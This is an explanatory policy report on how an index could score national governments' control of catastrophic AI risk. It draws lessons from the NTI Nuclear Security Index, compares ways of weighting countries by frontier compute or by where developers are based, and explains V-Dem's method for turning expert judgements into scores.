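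Government action can also matter a great deal without affecting any company's grade. According to the institute, the US Commerce Department used export-control rules in June 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5, citing national security. The order came within days of the model's public release. NDTV describes the restriction as a ban on giving foreigners access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and reports that the Trump administration lifted it on 30 June. The reviewers' evidence had closed on 3 June, and none of their 37 indicators would have credited the US government anyway. Someone grading the United States would have to count the order as evidence of government control, and would also need to know why officials acted only after the release and whether the same rules would have let them stop the model's training.

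## What does the NTI Nuclear Security Index show about rating states on a catastrophic risk?

Since 2012 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which later helped make the Global Health Security Index, has scored governments on how well they protect nuclear material and facilities. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb, so NTI, like anyone rating states on catastrophic AI risk, has to judge safeguards against a catastrophe that has never happened.

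NTI published the seventh edition of its Nuclear Security Index on 15 September 2026. Its research partner, part of the Economist Group, was the Economist Intelligence Unit in 2012 and now goes by the name Economist Enterprise. NTI divides countries into three rankings:

| Ranking | Which countries | Number in 2026 | Categories scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: Secure Materials | Those with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material | 22 | All five |
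| Theft: Support Global Efforts | Those with less than 1 kg, or none | 154 | Three |
| Sabotage: Protect Facilities | Those with reactors or other nuclear facilities that saboteurs could attack | 48 | All five |

Weapons-usable material means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so NTI's threshold also covers countries that hold much less than a bomb needs.

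Most AI indices use the same indicators for every country, but NTI scores a country on its guards and inventories only if it has nuclear material to protect. It scores the others on their treaties, their laws, and conditions such as corruption that could help smugglers.

### How the points add up

The five categories are:

1. Quantities and Sites: how much material a country has, at how many places, and whether the stock is growing
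2. Security and Control Measures: guards, inventories, staff vetting, emergency response and cybersecurity
3. Global Norms: treaties, voluntary commitments and openness to outside review
4. Domestic Commitments and Capacity: laws that carry out the treaties, and an independent regulator
5. Risk Environment: political stability, quality of government, corruption and armed groups

In 2023 the ranking of countries with material had 74 subindicators, grouped into 21 indicators. NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023) explains that the researchers framed these as yes-or-no questions wherever they could, so that another team would be likely to reach the same answers. The score for an indicator is the share of the available points that a country earns:

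indicator score = 100 × points earned / points available

The index uses an absolute scale, so every country could score 100. It lists nine voluntary commitments that countries can join but gives points for no more than six.

The scores still let a country make up for a missing safeguard with points earned elsewhere. The indicator on insider threats has 11 points, one of which is for requiring staff to report suspicious behavior. The indicator is one of seven in its category, and there are five categories, so if all weights were equal, a country without this rule would lose only 100 / 11 / 7 / 5 = 0.26 points from its total. Yet insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to NTI (2026), and only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with material or facilities have such a rule. Sam Nunn, then NTI's co-chairman, said in 2012 that global nuclear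 security is "only as strong as the weakest link in the chain" (Security Today, *Nuclear Threat Initiative Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security*, 2012). He was talking about countries, but the same is true of the safeguards at a single site, and a weighted sum can't reflect that.

The index's actual weights are not equal. NTI sets them with advice from an international panel, which had 14 members in 2026, and readers can substitute their own weights. Two of the panel's members work on security for the governments of Argentina and Nigeria, both of which NTI scores, though all members serve in a personal capacity.

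NTI also publishes weights derived statistically from the data alone. Items that explain most of the variation between countries get more weight. Security and Control Measures gets 40 percent of the total and Quantities and Sites gets 3 percent, none of which goes to the quantity of material. NTI warns readers not to treat these weights as an alternative to the experts' weights, because they don't reflect how much each item matters.

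### How the United States lost ten points

The United States scored 66 in 2026, down from 76 in the previous edition, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS. No country has lost more points between two editions. The index's five categories cover quite different facts about the country.

The country's score for Quantities and Sites has always lowered its overall score. In 2012 the country came 13th, level with Belgium, and would have come second but for its large number of nuclear sites, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012). The index gives three points to a country with one site and none to a country with 100 or more. The AI readiness indices, by contrast, give more points for more computing power.

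For Security and Control Measures, the researchers mostly record what a country's rules require. In March 2026 CNN reported, based on an internal document, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, was proposing to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 percent (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). Officials said the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. If the written requirements don't change, a cut like this might lower the country's score in the category only slightly or not at all.

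Under Global Norms, the United States lost points because it suspended some international cooperation. But NTI (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the erosion of the commission's independence, which belongs under Domestic Commitments and Capacity. President Trump's executive orders required the commission to reorganize, and his administration cut about a tenth of its staff. In the 2023 sabotage ranking, having an independent regulator determined 42 percent of a country's score in this category. If the theft ranking gave it a similar weight, and the five categories counted equally, a country that went from full marks to zero on it would lose 0.42 × 100 / 5 = 8.4 points.

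The Risk Environment category can also lower the American score. In 2018 the researchers blamed a setback in that category on less effective government, according to Asia Pacific Security Magazine.

The American case is good evidence that an index can detect a loss of control before anything terrible happens. The White House issued its orders in 2025, and the country's score fell in 2026. A count of statutes would probably have missed the change. Allison MacFarlane, a former chair of the commission, shares NTI's judgement. She told Nilsen that political influence over a regulator puts the whole country at risk.

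### Seven editions

| Edition | Countries with at least 1 kg | Countries that had left the list since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 32 | – |
| 2014 | 25 | Austria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2016 | 24 | Uzbekistan |
| 2018 | 22 | Argentina, Poland |
| 2020 | 22 | None |
| 2023 | 22 | None |
| 2026 | 22 | None |

Ten countries removed all or most of their nuclear material in six years, and none has done so since. Security measures stopped improving even earlier. Tabirian (2016), in *Global Nuclear Security Progress Stalled*, reported that the 2016 edition found no improvement in them over 2014. In 2023 the median score of countries with material fell by 2.5 points, the first decline in the index's history, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. In the same edition, the median score of poorer countries without material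 rose by 3.5 points.

The 2026 edition found more decline. Russia fell seven points to 47. It has suspended international cooperation, and SBS reports that it has produced about 4,000 kilograms of weapons-usable material since 2023, enough for more than 300 weapons. Iran is 21st with 31 points, and North Korea is last with 25. NTI also named 12 countries that it considers a new driving force for progress, but it found slow or stalled progress in most countries with material or facilities. For example, 33 of the 50 countries and areas hold joint exercises between a site's guards and outside forces, and no country has introduced a requirement for them since 2023.

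Comparisons between editions of the NTI Index are more reliable than those between editions of most AI indices. Whenever NTI changes its method, it rescores earlier editions under the new rules, using the information that researchers would have had at the time. China's jump from 23rd to sixth in the Government AI Readiness Index would be much easier to interpret if Oxford Insights had done the same.

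### Published rules and secret ones

The most obvious objection is that the researchers don't visit nuclear sites. They can't find out how thick a wall is or which locks a plant uses, because that information is secret for good reason. NTI replies that a country with suitable laws is more likely to have sound procedures at each site. That is reasonable, but NTI calls it an assumption, and nobody can check it without access to the sites.

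The index gives some credit for outside inspection. A country can earn up to five points for an IAEA mission that reviews its physical protection. It gets one point just for requesting or scheduling a mission, two for having hosted one at any time, and five for publishing the full report.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Israel and North Korea publish none of their nuclear security rules, and some other countries publish only a few. NTI invites governments to correct its preliminary scores and to explain rules that outsiders can't see. If a secretive government doesn't reply, the researchers give it a zero or use a proxy. Where the military guards the material, for instance, they judge the protection by how sophisticated the country's military operations are.

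NTI defends the low scores by arguing that secrecy reduces other countries' confidence. This makes sense if the scores are meant to measure how much a government reassures its neighbors, but less sense if they are meant to estimate how easily someone could steal plutonium there. Because secrecy lowers the score, a government can raise it by publishing a rule it has had for years.

NTI's offer to let governments correct their scores has worked worst for the countries that matter most, those with weapons-usable nuclear material. For the 2023 edition, NTI gave 49 governments three and a half months to comment, and 26 replied, including only ten of the 22 with such material. NTI says that more than half of the governments in that group took part in the reviews for its first three editions. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United Kingdom replied in 2023. Some governments also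 contradicted their own answers from earlier years, so official replies aren't always reliable.

The NTI Nuclear Security Index partly accounts for military stocks, although critics sometimes say it ignores them. Its definition of weapons-usable material isn't limited to civilian stocks, and countries get up to two points for declaring their military material. But the main treaty on protecting nuclear material covers only civilian material, so a government's record on that treaty is weak evidence of how its armed forces guard their plutonium.

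The specialized research may not add much to the ranking, since anyone with the World Bank's figures could have guessed much of it. Among the 22 countries, the 2023 scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the World Bank's rating of regulatory quality, so a general measure of good government accounts for about 79% of the variation. Some of this overlap is built in, because NTI itself scores corruption and the quality of government. The specialized questions are more useful for finding particular gaps, such as the missing duty to report suspicious colleagues.

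### Did it change what governments do?

In the staff profile *Scott A. Roecker*, NTI credits its index with helping to shape the agenda of the nuclear security summits and spurring countries to act. It has also built a tool that shows governments how many points they would gain from each step, such as ratifying a treaty.

The summits explain the fall from 32 countries to 22 better than NTI's scores do. Heads of government met four times between 2010 and 2016 and made specific promises in front of one another. Ukraine promised at the first summit, in April 2010, to give up its highly enriched uranium, 21 months before NTI published its first scores. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the summit pledges with steady increases in funding for the IAEA's nuclear security office. NTI kept publishing after the summits ended, but the number of countries soon stopped falling. The remaining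 countries include every nuclear-armed state, so they were always going to be harder to persuade. But if publishing scores were enough on its own, at least one or two more would probably have left the list in eight years.

The United Arab Emirates is the best recent candidate for a country that improved its security because of the index. Its score for Security and Control Measures rose from 66 to 86 between 2023 and 2026 after it tightened its rules on cybersecurity, staff vetting and the protection of facilities. It now ranks fourth of 48 for protecting facilities from sabotage. In Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking*, the head of the nuclear regulator cites the result as proof that its rules work. That shows the regulator cares about the ranking, but not that the ranking caused the new rules. The country was also bringing its first nuclear power plant, Barakah,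 into full operation then and had plenty of other reasons to tighten security. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a plant is safe, since NTI lists Barakah among the plants that have come under military attack.

Better evidence that ratings can change what governments do comes from other fields. Since 2001, the US State Department has published an annual report that sorts countries into tiers by their efforts against human trafficking. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, as were countries on the department's watch list.

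However, passing a law does not necessarily reduce trafficking, and fear of sanctions may explain part of the effect. The United States can withhold aid from countries in the lowest tier, while NTI has no similar penalty to impose.

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company, is a closer comparison because a low rank carried no formal penalty. *The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Kelley, Simmons and Rush Doshi, concluded that the ranking had considerable influence on business regulation around the world. India's government organized a campaign across its ministries to improve its position, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. But the World Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank.

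That influence also made the ranking worth manipulating. The World Bank suspended it in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data. A law firm that the Bank hired reported in September 2021 that staff had changed China's figures for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior officials, while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. The changes put China 78th instead of 85th. One of the officials named in the report rejected its conclusions. The Bank ended the ranking on the day it released the report.

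Seven places in the middle of a business ranking were apparently worth that much trouble. A government could go to even more trouble over a score that labeled it unable to control a dangerous AI model, especially if it hosts frontier developers. The publisher would need money, data and a platform from people who don't depend on the governments it scores, which is not easy to arrange. Even NTI, a private nonprofit, held its 2026 launch with a British government department, according to its *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership*, and it ranks the United Kingdom. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but a government with a bad result could easily use it to cast doubt on them.

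### Nuclear material and AI models

| | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What can outsiders count? | Kilograms, though they have to estimate secret stocks | Chips and data centers, but not copies of a model |
| How much is dangerous? | The IAEA gives rough amounts for one bomb | No agreed level, though some laws use computing power as a threshold |
| Who holds it? | Mostly states, and companies that need a license | Mostly private developers |
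| Which treaty applies? | A convention on physical protection, whose amended version 47 countries have yet to ratify | None that sets security rules for frontier models |
| Is there a common standard? | IAEA guidance, which is due for revision | Voluntary commitments and differing national rules |
| How fast does it change? | The same number of countries has had material since 2018 | Developers release new frontier models every few months |

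Some of nuclear security's advantages over AI as a subject for an index are smaller than they look. In 2012 NTI corrected Norway's position because of an error in how much material the country had, which should be among the easiest things to measure. When NTI launched the index, it stressed that there was no global consensus on which security steps mattered most. So the lack of an agreed standard for frontier AI makes an index harder to build and easier to dispute, but doesn't rule one out.

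NTI can score states in its sabotage ranking even though companies run many of the nuclear power plants, because a regulator licenses each plant, sends inspectors and can shut it down. An AI index could score governments on the same powers over AI developers. Many would score zero on licensing, since a frontier developer can typically begin training without a license, while a company needs one before it starts a reactor. Those scores would still be informative.

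A more serious difference is that AI changes faster. Researchers did most of the work for the 2023 edition between June 2022 and February 2023, and NTI published it that July. The next edition came out three years later. That gap is tolerable for plutonium, but NTI still had to make a major revision to its cybersecurity questions in 2026, and it now cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for testing defenses every year. A three-year-old score for AI oversight would describe a government's powers over models that developers had long since replaced.

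The biggest difference from AI is that nuclear theft removes material, so a careful count can reveal it. Much of nuclear security depends on this kind of accounting, and NTI gives points for measuring material, keeping an inventory and dividing a site into areas where staff compare what went in with what came out. Someone who steals a frontier model copies its weights and leaves the developer's copy in place, so an inventory could not reveal the theft. An AI index would have to score the controls that prevent or detect copying, such as access limits and monitoring.

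## Should a country's score be weighted by its frontier compute and developers?

NTI assesses guards and inventories only in countries that have nuclear material to guard. A global AI index that publishes an unweighted average counts every country equally, whether or not it has a frontier developer. If the American score for control of catastrophic risk fell by 40 points and 40 countries without a frontier developer each gained one point, the world average wouldn't change.

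One remedy is to weight countries by their share of frontier compute, the large clusters of specialized chips on which developers train and run frontier AI. Another is to weight them by the number of frontier developers they host. Either weighting should apply to the world average and not change any country's own score.

### Weights and exposure

Let s(i) be country i's score for control, from 0 to 100, and w(i) its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then:

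world score = Σ w(i) × s(i)

The points that a country lacks, 100 − s(i), show how far its control falls short. Multiplied by the weight, they give the country's uncontrolled exposure, and its share of the world's total is:

share of uncontrolled exposure = w(i) × (100 − s(i)) / Σ w(j) × (100 − s(j))

Here is an example with three countries and invented scores.

| | Weight | Score | Weight × score | Uncontrolled exposure | Share of exposure | Gain in world score from 10 more points |
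|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.75 | 40 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 81% | 7.5 |
| Country B | 0.15 | 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 14% | 1.5 |
| Country C | 0.10 | 70 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5% | 1.0 |
| World | 1.00 | | 44.5 | 55.5 | 100% | |

The unweighted average is 53.3, almost nine points higher than the weighted one, because Country C's good score counts as much as Country A's poor one. The last column is probably the most useful for deciding where to focus effort. Ten more points in Country A would raise the world score as much as 75 more in Country C, which can gain only 30.

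The fourth column shows why the weights shouldn't enter a country's own score. Ranking countries by weight × score would put Country A first, although it has the worst control of the three.

A weighted average also lets one country's high score offset another's low one. If one failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, the lowest score among the countries with frontier developers matters too, and a publisher should print it beside the average. The exposure formula also assumes that danger grows in proportion to compute, so a country with a fifth of the world's compute and a score of 50 gets the same result as one with a tenth and a score of zero.

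### What the real weights look like

The weights in the example are close to the real ones for early 2025. In March of that year, the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputers by performance and China about 15 percent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that such figures for China are lower bounds, because outsiders can verify only some of the systems.

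Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, has since used customs records to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI compute supplied since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself.

Counting compute by owner gives a different result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

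The nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in summer 2026 give a rough count of developers by country. Five are American, if Google DeepMind counts as American, three are Chinese and one is French.

The next table applies each set of weights to the invented scores of 40 for the United States, 50 for China and 70 for every other country.

| Basis for the weights | United States | China | Everyone else | World score | US share of exposure | China's share of exposure |
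|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of clusters, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 44.5 | 81% | 14% |
| Destination of chips, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 46.4 | 81% | 9% |
| Owner of chips, end of 2025 | 71% | 5% | 24% | 47.7 | 81% | 5% |
| Number of developers, summer 2026 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 46.7 | 63% | 31% |

The American weight in the ownership row is too low because "everyone else" includes American firms outside the big five, such as xAI. Even so, the world score varies by only about three points and the United States has most of the exposure in every row, while China's share varies sixfold. From these scores, a publisher could safely say that the American regime matters most, but not how much less China's matters.

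A country's share of compute also depends on the unit used to measure it. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports from Epoch's data that China received about 18 percent of AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to measure China's share in gigawatts of electric power, and gets about 11 percent instead of 5.

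Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counted chips that Chinese companies use remotely and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure it claimed was accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's weight by that count would be about 16 percent, three times its weight by ownership.

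### Place, owner or user

A country's compute weight depends on whether chips are counted by location, user or owner. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has used 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. Those chips would count toward Malaysia by location, China by user, and the cloud company's home country by owner.

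The planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is a far bigger case. The Emirati company G42 is to build it by about 2030 and run it with several American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimates its eventual capacity at 20 million H100-equivalents, more than Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world today. The campus would give the United Arab Emirates one of the largest weights in the index if compute were assigned by location, though much of it could count as American if compute were assigned by user.

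Britain's weight depends almost entirely on how an index treats DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
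| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

DeepMind accounts for 26 percent of the five developers' total. The UK gets all of that weight if DeepMind counts as British and none if it counts as American. Even 13 percent, half of DeepMind's share, would exceed the roughly 10 percent of AI supercomputer performance that all countries outside the United States and China together hosted in March 2025. Poleg, who charts the training compute of notable models by country, would arrive at that 13 percent by dividing each model equally among the countries associated with it, but the result is hard to defend as a measure of what British officials could stop.

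A better approach is to choose the basis for weighting according to the government power being scored. Weighting by where the compute is located suits the power to inspect a cluster or cut off its electricity. An order to a company's executives works where the company is based. The US Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's Fable 5 was a private letter, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, and the model was offline within a day. Anthropic rents almost all its chips from cloud companies, but nobody had to find the servers for the order to work. Chip ownership matters for the power to make cloud companies report who rents their chips.

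Index publishers could print two weights side by side, one based on where the compute is located and one based on the developer's home country. The location data are still patchy. Epoch AI's records of individual sites cover an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Customs records have to fill in the rest, and they don't show which building the chips went to.

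### Four ways to build it

| Design | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | Treats every government alike, which suits response and recovery | The average hides the countries with frontier developers |
| A threshold for inclusion | Concentrates expensive research on a few countries | A small change can move a country in or out |
| Continuous weights | Has no sudden cut-off | The world score depends mostly on one country |
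| Separate tiers | Asks each government about powers it could actually have | Somebody has to draw the boundaries, and there is no single ranking |

NTI's one-kilogram threshold has no obvious counterpart in AI. A researcher could start with a University of Oxford count, reported in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, which found 33 countries with data centers that can run or train AI and 24 with the computing needed to train advanced models. However, 24 countries is a high count for an index about frontier developers.

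A threshold set at a fixed amount of compute would also cover more countries every year. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A single data center that Sesterce plans for 2028 in eastern France would have about 380,000. A threshold set at a share of the world total, say 1 percent, would avoid this problem, but it could leave out a country whose clusters could train a dangerous model, just because other countries had built more.

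Continuous weights avoid the cut-off, but they give the United States a weight of about 0.75, so its score largely determines the world score. A country with 0.1 percent of the world's compute could raise its own score from 0 to 100 and add only a tenth of a point to the world score, so its government would have little reason to answer a questionnaire.

Tiers look like the best basis. Iida and colleagues already separate "model makers" from "model takers", and an index of control could use three groups:

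- Host states have frontier developers or very large clusters. The United States and China clearly belong here, and France and the UK probably do.
- Supplier states control chips or the machines that make them, as Taiwan and the Netherlands do.
- All other states need to notice an AI-enabled attack or accident, respond to it and recover.

A country could belong to two groups and get a separate score in each. People would still argue about the boundaries, but a country that crossed one would be scored on different questions, whereas a country that fell below an inclusion threshold would be dropped from the index. Weights could then apply only within the host group. For response and recovery, where the aim is to protect people, population would be a more sensible weight than compute.

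### Objections to weighting

Openly released models raise a serious objection to weighting, because the danger is no longer confined to the computers that trained them. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon made the model's weights public, as the market commentator Heffernan (2026) recounts in *United States vs China*. Anyone with enough chips can now run it, even in a country with no developer and almost no weight in the index. However, the index's exposure weights should measure where a government can still prevent harm, which is the developer's home country until release. An open release makes that government's decision more important, since nobody can recall the copies. The objection does succeed against index weights based on compute alone, which could give China 5 or 10 percent even if its companies released most of the strongest open models. It also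 strengthens the case for scoring every country on its response.

Some governments have leverage without hosting any developer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The Dutch firm ASML does not ship its most advanced chip-making machines to China, as Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Weighting by compute would give Taiwan and the Netherlands tiny weights, which is a good reason for a supplier tier. Their leverage is slow, though, because withholding chips affects what a developer can train in a year or two but not a model it is training today.

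The supplier tier should probably also include the main countries that chips are smuggled through, because a compute weight would not reflect how well they police their ports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in those two years.

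Weights also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Banyan Hill reports that the American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It could fall again. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because power grids, permits and political opposition are slowing construction at home while Gulf states offer energy and capital.

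Old weights are easy to replace, since the data on chips arrive more often than any team could rescore a country's laws. The harder problem is that new weights can change the world score when no government has done anything. With the invented scores of 40, 50 and 70, a shift in weights from 0.72, 0.10 and 0.18 to 0.78, 0.10 and 0.12 lowers the world score from 46.4 to 44.6. A publisher can separate the two causes exactly:

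change in world score = Σ (average weight × change in score) + Σ (average score × change in weight)

The averages are for each country over the two editions. In this example, the first sum is zero and the second is −1.8, so the whole fall comes from changes in where companies put their chips.

Compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI used only about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the rest served its users. Google and Meta also run advertising and recommendation systems on their AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Clever design can make up for a lack of chips. Stanford HAI reports that the small model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

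Weighting scores by compute could badly understate the need for control in China. Heffernan cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of what a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute would mean. That advantage would imply a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models. If a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of ability, Chinese developers would reach that level about six and a half months after American ones, yet China's weight would be several times smaller.

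One answer is to flatten the weights by raising each country's share of compute, c(i), to a power a between 0 and 1:

w(i) = c(i)^a / Σ c(j)^a

With a = 1, the weights are proportional to compute, and with a = 0, all the included countries count equally. Setting a = 0.5 in the original example changes the weights from 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 to about 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. The world score rises to 48.5, and Country A's share of the exposure falls from 81 to 64 percent. Nobody has evidence for the right value of a, but a publisher could show results for several values and make only the claims that hold for all of them. In this example, Country A has the most exposure at both a = 1 and a = 0.5.

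Finally, a government may see a large weight as a penalty for success. It would have some reason to complain if the weight lowered its score, as having many nuclear sites lowers the American score in NTI's index. Under the formulas above, Country A scores 40 whether it has 75 percent of the world's compute or 5 percent. It could halve its exposure, from 45 to 22.5, by raising its score from 40 to 70, without giving up any chips.

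Officials would still dislike a headline that their country had 81 percent of the world's uncontrolled exposure, and some might look for an easier way to lower the figure, such as encouraging their companies to build the next clusters in the Gulf. This would lower the country's weight if it were based on where compute is located, but not if it were based on the developers' home country. The same developers would be training the same models in either case.

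## How can expert judgements of national oversight be turned into a score?

The weighting examples used invented scores of 40, 50 and 70. For real scores, a publisher could look up a regulator's legal powers and budget, but people who know the institution would have to judge whether it would use those powers against a minister's wishes.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, turns judgements like these into numbers. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Research assistants record facts that anyone can observe. For everything else, typically five experts on each country answer the same questions without consulting each other. One question asks how far the state respects freedom from political killings, on a scale from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none).

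Questions that seem factual can still require judgement. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, by Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, cites a project that records supposedly plain facts about elections. Two of its coders gave the same answer in 83 percent of cases on average, and in only 58 percent on the question with the least agreement. The legal questions in an index therefore need a second coder too.

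### Strict and lenient raters

The obvious way to combine five answers is to average them, as the Future of Life Institute does with its reviewers' grades for AI companies. This goes wrong when experts use the scale differently. As Pemstein and colleagues put it, "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'" V-Dem's model allows for this by giving each rater a personal scale. Rater r puts state i in category k when:

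t(r,k−1) < b(r) × z(i) + error ≤ t(r,k)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z(i) | The state's true level on the feature in question, where 0 is roughly average. It is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers estimate from several imperfect observations. |
| b(r) | How closely the rater's answers follow the true level. If b is near zero, the answers are practically noise. |
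| error | A random mistake, usually between −1 and 1 |
| t(r,k) | The rater's threshold between category k and the next one up |

Suppose two experts rate a regulator's independence on a scale from 1 to 4. The true level is z = 0.2, both experts have b = 1, and neither makes an error.

| | Thresholds | Range for a 2 | Range for a 3 | Answer when z = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 |
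| Lenient rater | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 3 |

Both experts correctly perceive the same level of independence. But if strict experts rate one country and lenient experts rate another, the second country's average rating will be a full point higher even if the two regulators are equally independent. The second country would still get a 3 if its regulator were somewhat less independent, at z = −0.3.

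Averages can also change because the experts change, even if nothing in the country has changed. If five lenient experts all answer 3, and the next year two stricter experts who answer 2 replace two of them, the average falls to (3 × 3 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 2.6.

Random error adds to the problem. With b = 1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the strict rater answers 2 only 38 percent of the time and 3 another 29 percent. An expert with the same standards but errors a third as large would answer 2 about 80 percent of the time. A plain average gives both experts the same weight.

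### Working backwards from the answers

Nobody knows z, b or t in advance, so V-Dem's software estimates them together. It tries many combinations of values and favors those that make the experts' actual answers likely. An expert whose answers rise and fall with the others' gets a higher b and more influence on the result. If an expert always answers a little lower than the others, the software estimates higher thresholds for that expert. It produces 1,800 plausible values of z for each case. V-Dem publishes the median as the score, along with the narrowest range that holds 68 percent of the values.

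Expert ratings can be compared across countries only if different experts have rated some of the same things. If French experts rate only France and Japanese experts rate only Japan, a higher French average could mean a better regulator or more lenient experts. The Global Index on Responsible AI asks one local expert per country for documents. A publisher who asked for judgements in the same way couldn't tell whether a low score was due to weak oversight or a strict expert.

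V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and others to rate several more countries for a single year. Many experts decline because they don't know another country well enough. Since 2016 V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases. The descriptions don't include a country or year, so any expert can rate them.

In the example, a vignette describing a regulator at z = 0 would get a 2 from the strict rater and a 3 from the lenient one. Both have read the same text, so the difference has to come from the raters. V-Dem writes each vignette to fall near one of the thresholds, because raters with different standards are most likely to disagree there. In 2018, V-Dem replaced about a fifth of its vignettes after experts had ranked them inconsistently.

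When experts' ratings overlap little, the software has little information for correcting them. Pemstein and colleagues set it to start from the average of the raw answers, weighted by the experts' stated confidence, and to depart from it only where the data support a change. A country whose experts have rated nothing else will therefore score close to that average.

The ranges matter as much as the scores. In the best case, with n experts who all have b = 1, the standard deviation of the estimate is:

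1 / √(1 + n)

The 1 under the root stands for the starting assumption. Five experts give 0.41, so a state with an estimated z of 0.2 has a 68 percent range from about −0.2 to 0.6, which covers both a 2 and a 3 on the strict rater's scale. To be 97.5 percent sure that one state is ahead of another, a reader would need a gap of 1.96 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 1.13, which is more than a whole category in the example. Real ranges are typically wider, because experts report only a category and the software also has to estimate their thresholds. Five ordinary experts per state therefore cannot reliably rank all 15 states on one question, although they could separate the strongest from the weakest.

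### Evidence for and against V-Dem's method

Simulated data can test the method because the true values are known. In *Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) simulated experts with preset errors and thresholds, then compared how well V-Dem's model and alternatives, including averages, medians and another latent-variable method, recovered the true values. Pemstein and colleagues report that V-Dem's model tends to do as well as the alternatives or better, even when the simulated experts behave in ways that suit a rival method. Marquardt and Pemstein both helped develop V-Dem's model, but the result is plausible because the model corrects for differences between experts that an average ignores. The gain would be much smaller if all experts used the scale in the same way and were equally careful.

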